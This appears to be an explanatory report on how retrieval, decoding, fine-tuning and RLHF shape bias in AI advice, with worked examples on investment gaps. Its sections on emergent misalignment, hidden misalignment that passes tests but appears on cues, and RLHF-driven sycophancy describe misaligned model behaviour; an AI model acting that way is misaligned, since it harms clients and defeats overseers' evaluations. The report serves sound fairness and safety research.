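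Reward models can also favour some people's views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with survey answers and found that the scores matched some demographic groups' opinions better than others', with a similar ranking of groups across models. When a language model does the judging, small details affect its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic change of order in the scoring instructions changed the winner for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. None of these experiments measured whether best-of-*n* selection gives matched clients different advice.

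### Models that fill in the blanks

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it computes token probabilities for every blank, and the software fills in some of the blanks, in any order. This repeats until none are left. The software therefore determines which blanks to fill next as well as which tokens to write there.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* shows how much the second decision can matter. Its main subject is LLaDA, an open diffusion model. When asked for a story about a manager, LLaDA gave a 66 percent probability to a female main character, but its default sampler wrote one in only 21 percent of stories. To compare 60 occupations, the researchers fitted

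$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

where *b* is the model's own probability of a woman and *s* is the share of women in the stories. A sampler that followed the model would have α = 0 and β = 1. LLaDA's default had α = −0.79, a shift towards men, and β = 1.80, an exaggeration of whatever lean the model had. For a *b* of 66 percent, this equation predicts that about 60 percent of the stories would be about women, so the manager is an extreme case.

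The exaggeration comes from how the default sampler chooses positions. It drafts a token for every blank, keeps the drafts with the highest probabilities and erases the rest. Suppose a position has probabilities of 0.6 for "he" and 0.4 for "she", and the sampler keeps a drafted "he" half the time and a drafted "she" a fifth of the time. In each round it keeps "he" with probability 0.30 and "she" with probability 0.08, and otherwise erases the draft and tries again. If the probabilities stay the same, the story ends up with "he" 0.30/0.38 = 79 percent of the time. In one real step, a position where the sampler had drafted "She" ranked 25th of 28 for keeping, but it would have ranked third under a rule that ignored which token the sampler had drawn.

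Rejecting unlikely drafts favours the majority, so by itself it should have produced more female managers. The order of writing helps explain the reversal. LLaDA's sampler fills in the words it is most confident about first, and those words tended to make a man more likely before any pronoun appeared. Rejecting unlikely drafts then favoured "he". To test this, the researchers stopped stories just before the first gendered word and finished them all in random order. On prompts where the model started out roughly balanced, 69 percent of the stories begun in order of confidence had male main characters, compared with 49 percent of those begun in random order.

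Filling more positions per step made the shift worse. On balanced prompts, the default sampler wrote men in 55 percent of stories when it filled one position per step and in 80 percent when it filled four. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, since β stayed above 1.4 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3.

The proposed remedy, Fork-First Sampling, settles the character's gender before the software writes anything else. While every position is still blank, it draws "she", "he" or "they" from the model's probabilities and writes that word where a pronoun for the main character is most likely to go. The usual sampler then fills in the rest. Because the pronoun is already in place, the software can't reject it, and no earlier text can influence it. The method lowered β to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, another diffusion model, and requires one extra computation by the model.

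A system that follows the model's probabilities reproduces the occupational stereotypes in them. Fork-First Sampling can instead draw characters' genders from a mix that someone chooses. When the target was equal shares of women and men, it came within 1.4 points, and at least 98 percent of the stories kept the chosen gender. Naming the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3 percent of those stories remarked on the character's gender as unusual, compared with under half a percent normally.

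Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, found that sampling settings also change scores on a standard bias test. They asked three models (LLaDA, a later version of LLaDA, and Dream) 10,000 questions from an open-ended form of BBQ, under 24 combinations of settings for the order and speed of writing. Each model's bias score on ambiguous questions varied by more than 40 percent across the settings, and the ranking of the models changed too. LLaDA always took the most probable token in these tests, so randomness doesn't explain its variation. Results from some of the fastest settings are less informative because the models, especially Dream, often failed to answer in the required form.

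Extra training to reduce bias lowered the average score but left much of the variation. After one kind of training, LLaDA ranked anywhere from least to most biased of the three, depending on the settings. A company that tested such a model at a slow setting and then sped it up for customers could not rely on its test results.

### From products and stories to personal advice

The length results apply most directly to an adviser that picks a fund or an insurance policy by generating its name from a fixed list, and are only weak evidence about one that writes a page of free text. The experiments also used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and counted a recommendation as right if the customer later reviewed the product. That doesn't measure whether the advice was good, because a pension fund can be a bad choice even if many similar customers bought it.

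Unlike advice, a story requires the model to invent a person. When *Who Gets Unmasked?* used texts that stated someone's pronouns, LLaDA's default sampler did not increase misgendering, because the stated pronoun was usually already the most probable one. (Both models often got rarer pronouns such as "xe" wrong under every sampler.) This suggests that the sampler matters less for facts a client has given than for what the model must guess, such as how much risk the client wants to take.

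The same study's survey questions are closer to advice because the model had to choose among listed options. At a temperature of 1, the default samplers chose one answer at least 90 percent of the time on 14 to 16 percent of the questions, even though the model itself assigned no answer to those questions a probability above 70 percent. A diffusion model choosing between two suitable funds could favor one in the same way, but neither study of diffusion models tested personal advice.

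Fork-First Sampling would also need changes before an adviser could use it. It places a single token, while a fund's name usually takes several. It would choose the recommendation before the model had written any reasons, so the explanation the client read would have to fit that choice.

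## How does fine-tuning on an organisation's own data change its advice?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which retrieval and decoding leave unchanged. Replacing a document or resetting the temperature therefore does not undo the effect of fine-tuning.

### How training copies past advice

In supervised fine-tuning, an organisation collects clients' questions together with the answers its advisers gave. Software then adjusts the model to make those answers more probable, by reducing the loss

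$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Here *xᵢ* is the question in record *i*, *yᵢ,ₜ* is token *t* of the adviser's answer, *N* is the number of records, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula has no term for whether the advice was good or fair.

Suppose a bank's files contain equal numbers of women and men with the same age, income, savings and goals. Past advisers told every woman to hold 40 percent in stocks and every man to hold 55. A model that ignores gender does best by giving each figure a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that uses gender to give the recorded figure a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.05. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the model towards an advice gap of −15 percentage points.

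Real advisers are less uniform. If they recommended 40 percent in a share *q* of similar cases, and the model gives that figure a probability *p*, the average loss is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a perfectly fitted model reproduces the advisers' mixture. Suppose advisers recommended 40 percent to 70 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men, and 55 percent to everyone else. The women's average is 44.5 percent and the men's is 50.5, a gap of six points. Sampling from the fitted model would preserve that gap, while greedy decoding would widen it to 15 points. But organisations usually stop training after a few passes through the data, so the model may copy the pattern only partly.

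A fine-tuned model can copy bias from its training data. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to translate from Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Models trained on balanced translations used "he" and "she" about equally, while those trained on translations that followed gender stereotypes reproduced the stereotypes heavily.

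### Why deleting the gender field may not help

Even if the bank deleted gender from its files before training, the model could still learn the gender gap through clients' occupations. Suppose half the clients are nurses and half are web developers with the same pay, 80 percent of the nurses are women, and 80 percent of the developers are men. If advisers had recommended 40 percent in stocks to every woman and 55 percent to every man, the files would contain mostly 40s for nurses and mostly 55s for developers. The table shows the average percentage in stocks that a perfectly fitted model would recommend.

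| Decoding | Nurses | Developers | All women | All men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 43 | 52 | 44.8 | 50.2 | −5.4 |
| Greedy | 40 | 55 | 43 | 52 | −9 |

Deleting the field reduces the gap but doesn't close it. It also gives male nurses the cautious advice that used to go only to women. A matched-pair test that changed the gender but not the occupation would find no gap.

Phrasing, hobbies and family details can reveal gender too. If the remaining text identifies a client's gender correctly in a share *a* of cases, equally often for women and men, the gap under sampling is

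$$G = -15\,(2a-1)^2$$

This gives the −5.4 in the table at 80 percent accuracy and −12.2 at 95 percent. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, clients' own words accounted for most of the gender difference in recommended diversified stock holdings.

Some of what people write is relevant to the advice. A nurse may have a more secure job than a developer, which could justify holding more stocks rather than fewer. So the bank can't just delete everything that correlates with gender.

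### Clients and outcomes missing from the files

Training can produce a gap even if every adviser treated every client well, because the files cover only people who became clients. Suppose half of the women in a town want cautious investments and half want growth. The bank has a cautious image among women, so 80 of every 100 cautious women become clients, but only 20 of every 100 growth-minded women do. Eighty percent of its female clients therefore want cautious investments, and its advisers rightly recommend them. A model trained on these files would tend to recommend cautious investments to a new female client who had not said what she wanted, although women in the town are equally likely to want growth.

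Some outcomes are missing too, because organisations see results only for advice that clients followed. Suppose a clinic recommends a scan to 100 men and 100 women with the same symptoms, and ten people in each group are ill. Eighty men and 50 women go. If those who go are as likely to be ill as those who don't, the scans find eight ill men and five ill women. If the clinic then records everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, it trains its model on illness rates of 8 percent for men and 5 percent for women. Using data only from people who had scans would give the correct 10 percent for both groups, provided those people resembled the ones who stayed away.

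The bank has a similar problem if it keeps only "successful" advice. After a fall in the market, clients with 40 percent in stocks will have lost less than those with 55, so the bank would keep more of the cautious recommendations. It can't learn from its files how the women would have done with 55 percent over 20 years, because none of them received that advice.

These examples show how the errors can arise, not how common they are. None of the fine-tuning experiments described below used an organisation's real client files.

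### Small adapters and group fairness

Many organisations fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is much cheaper than changing the whole model. LoRA freezes each original table of numbers *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the rank is 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many.

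Ding and colleagues asked whether this saving harms smaller groups. Earlier studies had found that pruning, which removes parts of a model, can reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. A small adapter might likewise have room to learn only the most common patterns.

In experiments on hate-speech detection, face classification, translation and other tasks, LoRA was sometimes less fair than full fine-tuning, but often equally fair or fairer. With one image model, LoRA gave lower accuracy for the worst-served group, but the difference disappeared with a stronger model. LoRA's rank had little effect, and neither accuracy nor fairness depended clearly on a group's size. In the translation experiment, stereotyped training data biased models trained with either method, although Llama-2 picked up less of the bias with LoRA.

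Ding and colleagues caution that failing to find unfairness does not prove fairness. One of their tests also shows that an auditor could easily find a bias that isn't there. They asked models yes-or-no questions about the gender of the people who wrote 50,000 gender-neutral reviews. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "yes" more than 99 percent of the time, while the LoRA version answered "no" 99 percent of the time. Both models kept these preferences when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were reversed, so they were favouring a word rather than judging the reviewers' gender.

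### Does harmless training weaken earlier safeguards?

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid stereotypes before an organisation receives it. Fine-tuning on the organisation's data can weaken this training because it alters the same model, and the loss measures only how well the model reproduces the answers in the new records. If those records contain no refusals or "I don't know" answers, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops giving them.

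Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that even benign fine-tuning can make a model less safe, according to Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) cites later work by Qi and colleagues, which suggests one reason is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Training a model to begin every answer with a recommendation could therefore remove the openings that lead to a refusal.

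Taraghi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's social bias. They made 235 versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on two popular collections of ordinary conversations, then tested them on nine categories of BBQ. LoRA and a similar adapter method disturbed fairness less than methods that learn a string of numbers to place before each prompt, which more often made the models less accurate on the fairness questions. Results also depended on the original model, and answers to questions about nationality and sexual orientation were especially likely to change. Some of these changes did not show up in the overall scores. Training on code instead of conversations also tended to lower safety and fairness, so the subject of the data seemed to matter little.

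Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide evidence closer to advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of flawed answers, including bad financial, legal, career and medical advice. For 12 of the sets, they also trained models on good answers to the same questions. They then gave each model 400 ambiguous BBQ questions and measured how far the rate of discriminatory answers had moved towards its maximum:

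$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 10 to 28 percent, for example, gives a Δ of 0.20. Training on the flawed answers produced an average Δ of 0.236, while training on the good answers produced an average of −0.007, which is practically no effect.

The two studies are compatible. Domingues and colleagues used only LoRA, the gentler kind of method in Taraghi and colleagues' comparison, and an average across models and categories can hide changes in opposite directions. Domingues and colleagues' questions also left out nationality. A language model wrote the good financial, legal and career answers on request, so they are weak evidence of how an old habit recorded in a bank's files would affect a model's advice.

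Other tests of specialised models measured safety but not group bias. Paramkusham adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance. On a scale from zero to one, Gemma-2 2B's truthfulness score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training on healthcare and finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 0.02 after training on law and finance. Both became only slightly more likely to help with harmful requests. Safety had appeared to collapse in an early version of the results because the scoring program did not recognise refusals such as "I can't" when they contained a curly apostrophe.

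Medical training has often made models less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, safety scores fell after medical training from 5.60 to 4.50 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one family of medical models and got worse in three others. A clinic therefore can't assume that medical training makes a model safer.

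### When bad advice makes a model bad at everything

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is a much broader failure than group bias. A model that tells every client to put emergency savings into cryptocurrency has an advice gap of zero, even though its advice is dangerous.

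Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, careers and personal finance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then trained copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one field, and asked them 44 unrelated questions.

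Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any one of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors. In a mix of correct and subtly wrong health answers, 25 percent wrong was enough to cause some misalignment.

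Training on risky financial advice gives similar results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one such dataset, with 6,000 questions and answers that recommend actions such as borrowing to speculate or investing an emergency fund in volatile assets. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

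Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. Making such a persona more active lowers the loss on bad financial answers but also affects answers about everything else. The researchers found a direction in GPT-4o's internal numbers that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing the original model in that direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed the misalignment.

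*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated fields shared a pattern of this kind, which existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more fields made the misalignment worse.

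This is strong evidence that a persona is part of the mechanism, but the explanation is not settled. Domingues and colleagues also list theories based on the intent the training data imply and on the training process. Intent clearly matters for code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Group bias is one result of the wider failure. The table shows how often each model in Domingues and colleagues' study gave discriminatory answers to the ambiguous BBQ questions before training, and the average rate after training on the 13 flawed datasets.

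| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 10% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 3% |

The two newest models hardly changed, but newer models may still be susceptible. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited what the model could learn. Gemma-4-31B still became more deceptive. Some of Ministral's large increase may come from a general loss of ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points.

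An organisation's real files are less likely to cause such a collapse than these deliberately bad answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The bank's recommendations of 40 and 55 percent are also each sensible on their own. None of these experiments tested whether training on sensible but unequal advice would make a model misbehave more widely.

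### Training on examples written by a model

An organisation with few records may ask a language model to write more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied what happens when those examples are biased, and call the effect bias inheritance. They measure the share of generated examples with a bias ratio:

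$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_0| + |D_a|}$$

Here |*D₀*| is the number of real examples and |*Dₐ*| the number of generated ones. For their main gender tests, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 professional biographies, at ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. At 5 percent, the model had written 180 of the biographies.

The trained models became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. They also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men in all but one of the kinds of bias tested. In one version, the researchers asked for biographies without mentioning gender. This version produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations, even though the model had written more biographies of women than of men for most professions, so counting the women in the training data is not enough to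 rule out bias.

The researchers repeated this process over several rounds of training, mixing new real biographies with generated ones each time. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women with each round, and the models eventually became less accurate for both.

A larger experiment with GPT-4o mini had the opposite result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 89,600 biographies, half of which they had replaced with biased generated ones. The model then recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women, and it recommended hiring women more often. The researchers suspect that its earlier fairness training made it overcorrect, but they did not test this. An organisation can't predict the direction of the change from the generated examples alone.

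Li and colleagues tried three remedies. One put a warning before each generated example, such as "The following text may contain bias." This worked best for simple tasks and simple biases. Another replaced words that named a group with a blank. It helped most when only 5 percent of the data was generated, and became less effective at higher ratios, where the researchers think subtler cues have more influence. This is the nearest experimental evidence on deleting a gender field, and it agrees with the nurse and developer example. The third added a penalty to the loss:

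$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

Here φ(*x*, *y*) is the list of numbers that represents a question and its answer, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The penalty grows as the generated examples move away from the real ones. The penalty helped more with classification and salaries than with hiring choices, and no remedy worked in every case. It would also be a poor choice for the bank, because the bank's real examples contain the bias.

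Reading the generated examples may not reveal every problem. Domingues and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which reports that language models can transmit traits through hidden signals in their data. If a tendency to give women cautious advice could spread this way, an organisation's model might pick it up from fine-tuning on another model's text, even if reviewers saw no biased sentences. The experiments described here did not test whether this happens.

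### Repairing the records

One way to rebalance records is counterfactual data augmentation, which *Fairness Mediator* (2025) describes as adding counterfactual examples to the training data. The bank could copy each file, swap "woman" and "man" in the copy, and keep the recommendation. For both women and men, half the files would then recommend 40 percent and half 55 percent, so using the gender label would no longer lower the loss.

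This has three weaknesses. The average recommendation becomes 47.5 percent for both women and men, a compromise between two old habits that may suit nobody. The copies don't change the occupations, so nurses would still get 43 percent on average and developers 52. And if enough of the old pattern remained that the model gave a recommendation of 40 percent a probability of 0.51 for women and 0.49 for men, greedy decoding would restore the full 15-point gap.

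Asking qualified advisers to write new recommendations without seeing the client's gender or other irrelevant details would deal with all three. But this would be expensive, since 6,000 files at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The advisers would also still need to see details that matter medically, such as pregnancy.

Training can also target bias directly. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning three models on examples aimed at bias made them more resistant to it in all seven social categories tested. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a model fine-tuned on such preferences answered 97 percent of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, the most of any model compared. It also answered 97 percent of the disambiguated questions correctly, so it had not just learned to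 answer "unknown". These results show that fine-tuning can reduce stereotyped answers, but they don't show that it would close a gap in investment advice.

Paramkusham tested whether mixing old safety examples into the domain training would protect earlier training. In the two models that already had safety training, it raised the share of harmful requests they fulfilled by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 45 points in single cases. Preference training after the domain training made little difference.

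Emergent misalignment is easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by training the model further on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original levels. There is also no reason to expect a few good answers to remove a gap that thousands of the bank's own records support.

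### Testing before and after training

An organisation can measure how fine-tuning changed the gap by giving the model the same matched pairs before and after training and subtracting the first gap from the second. If the gap was −2 points before and −9 after, training changed it by −7 points. Some pairs should change occupation or phrasing along with gender, since the model may have learned to rely on those.

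One trained model is not enough, because repeating the training with a different random order can give a different result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls for several rounds of training and testing for this reason. If three runs produce changes of −4, −7 and −10 points, the average is −7, with a standard error of 1.7. Asking the first model more questions would not have shown this variation. With 400 matched pairs, testing the original model and three trained ones takes 3,200 answers if each question is asked once. The additional training runs are likely to cost more than the questions.

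The tests also have to measure ability, because fine-tuning that damaged a model could otherwise look like an improvement in fairness. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for models that score as unbiased only because they guess or otherwise fail at the task.

A general safety test also cannot replace a test of group bias. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to remove misalignment only hid it: the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A bank should therefore test its model with some questions in the same format as its training records, because any pattern the model learned from those records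 is most likely to appear there.

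## How does training on human feedback change whose interests advice serves?

Training on human feedback makes a model favour the answers people prefer when they compare two side by side, whereas fine-tuning on an organisation's files makes it reproduce the advice in them. The people comparing answers are often not the clients, and they judge an answer within minutes, while a client may wait twenty years to learn whether a retirement plan was good.

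### From comparisons to a trained adviser

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model fitted to their choices gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

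Only the difference between the scores matters. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, A's score must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's.

Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes that this training could exploit, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

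Here π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities and π the trained model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. A large β keeps the trained model close to where it started. The best solution is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

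*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a variant, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the last formula can be solved for the reward, which gives β ln(π\*/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so software can train the language model on the comparisons directly, by reducing

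$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where *y_w* is the answer the rater preferred and *y_l* the other one. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, RLHF and DPO lead to the same probabilities.

### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent

Suppose a client asks whether to invest some spare money or pay off part of a mortgage, and there are good reasons for either. If a share *p* of raters prefer "invest", the formulas above give

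$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{invest})}{\pi^{*}(\text{pay off})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{invest})}{\pi_0(\text{pay off})} \times \left[\frac{p}{1-p}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model recommends investing when *p* is 60 percent.

| β | Starting model recommends it 50% of the time | Starting model recommends it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

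The penalty changes the raters' odds in the same way that temperature changes the odds between tokens. But an operator can't simply reverse the effect at the decoding stage, because getting from 98 percent back to 60 would take a temperature of 10, which would turn the rest of the answer into nonsense.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even with a perfect reward model, standard RLHF reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model is evenly divided and β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from that model, is 1. They call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the trained model gives almost no weight to the minority's preference. Such minorities can be large, as they cite disagreement rates of 37 and 23 percent from two earlier projects that used trained raters.

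In their experiments with Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, they drew two answers to the same question and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token makes an exact text less probable. This makes the result less worrying for advice, because two texts of different lengths may recommend the same thing.

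Removing the penalty, by setting β to zero, would be worse for minorities, because a 51 percent majority would then be enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

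Operators sometimes want a model to favor the majority's view more strongly than its raters do. If 60 percent of raters correctly advise seeing a doctor about a symptom, a model that gives that advice 98 percent of the time is better than one that gives it 60 percent of the time. Favoring the majority causes harm when the minority is right or needs different advice.

### Whose preferences the reward contains

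The reward depends on the question and the answer but not on the rater. Suppose a client asks what to do with a spare $5,000 and says nothing else. Of the raters, 80 percent have steady salaries, and 70 percent of those prefer "invest it". The other 20 percent have irregular incomes, and 90 percent of those prefer "keep it in cash". Overall, 58 percent prefer investing. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model would recommend investing 96 percent of the time, including to people with irregular incomes, most of whom prefer cash. An auditor who compared the reward model with the pooled ratings would not detect this problem, because the two would match perfectly.

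A reward fitted only to the second group would favour cash. Xiao and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that no single reward can represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They also cite work that trains models on several rewards, but an adviser trained this way would need information about which reward applies to each client. Dividing raters by income stability seems reasonable because it affects how much cash someone needs, but dividing them by gender could build an advice gap into the system.

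*Reward Model Perspectives* found that reward models' scores best matched the survey answers of people from the American South with less formal education, and matched those of people with more extreme political views less well. Prompting an existing reward model to follow a particular group's preferences would be easier than training a new one, but the study found no evidence that such prompts overcome its biases.

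A reward model that scored all the options about equally would also match whichever group was most divided, so a match with Southerners doesn't mean that they supplied the ratings. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. In a second dataset, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, where 1 is perfect.

Recruiting different raters changes whose views count, but some biases are common to many raters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects French-language questions and people's votes on the answers. The paper warns that the votes may reflect an answer's style, its opening words or how quickly it appeared.

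A reward model's political lean may not come from its raters at all. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested open reward models on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and all the models favoured the left. They then trained new reward models only on data about what is true or false, leaving out explicitly political content. Those models usually leaned left too, and larger ones usually leaned further. Raters' politics can't fully explain this lean. One possible source is the language model each reward model was built on.

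### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference data. They argue that it would make a model's answers less varied even if the reward model and the training were perfect.

The formula for the best solution shows why. Suppose raters add α ln π₀(*y* | *x*) to an answer's real merit *u*, so that text the starting model finds likely gets a bonus. The result is

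$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

A model might start out recommending a famous fund 60 percent of the time and an equally suitable but little-known one 40 percent. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of recommending the famous fund from 1.5 to 1.5³. Its share becomes 77 percent, although the raters see no difference in merit.

Studies disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found nearly the reverse in short stories. As scored by an unrelated model, stories from one model family were 24.9 percent less surprising after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and 24.0 percent less after DPO.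 The studies measured different things, and neither looked at advice.

### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on this preference makes a model more agreeable.

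Suppose a client says that bonds can't lose value, and the starting model agrees in 30 percent of its answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction, the trained model agrees 34 percent of the time with β at 1 and 76 percent with β at 0.1. If the corrections score 0.2 higher instead, it agrees about 5 percent of the time with β at 0.1. Stronger training (a lower β) can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher.

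To measure which replies real reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

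This makes a good case that human feedback can cause sycophancy, but feedback may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at every stage of training. The table gives the average sycophancy score, in percent, calculated from the paper's results.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
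|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validating or failing to challenge the user | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in one model's agreement with opinions, came from further training on tasks with checkable answers.

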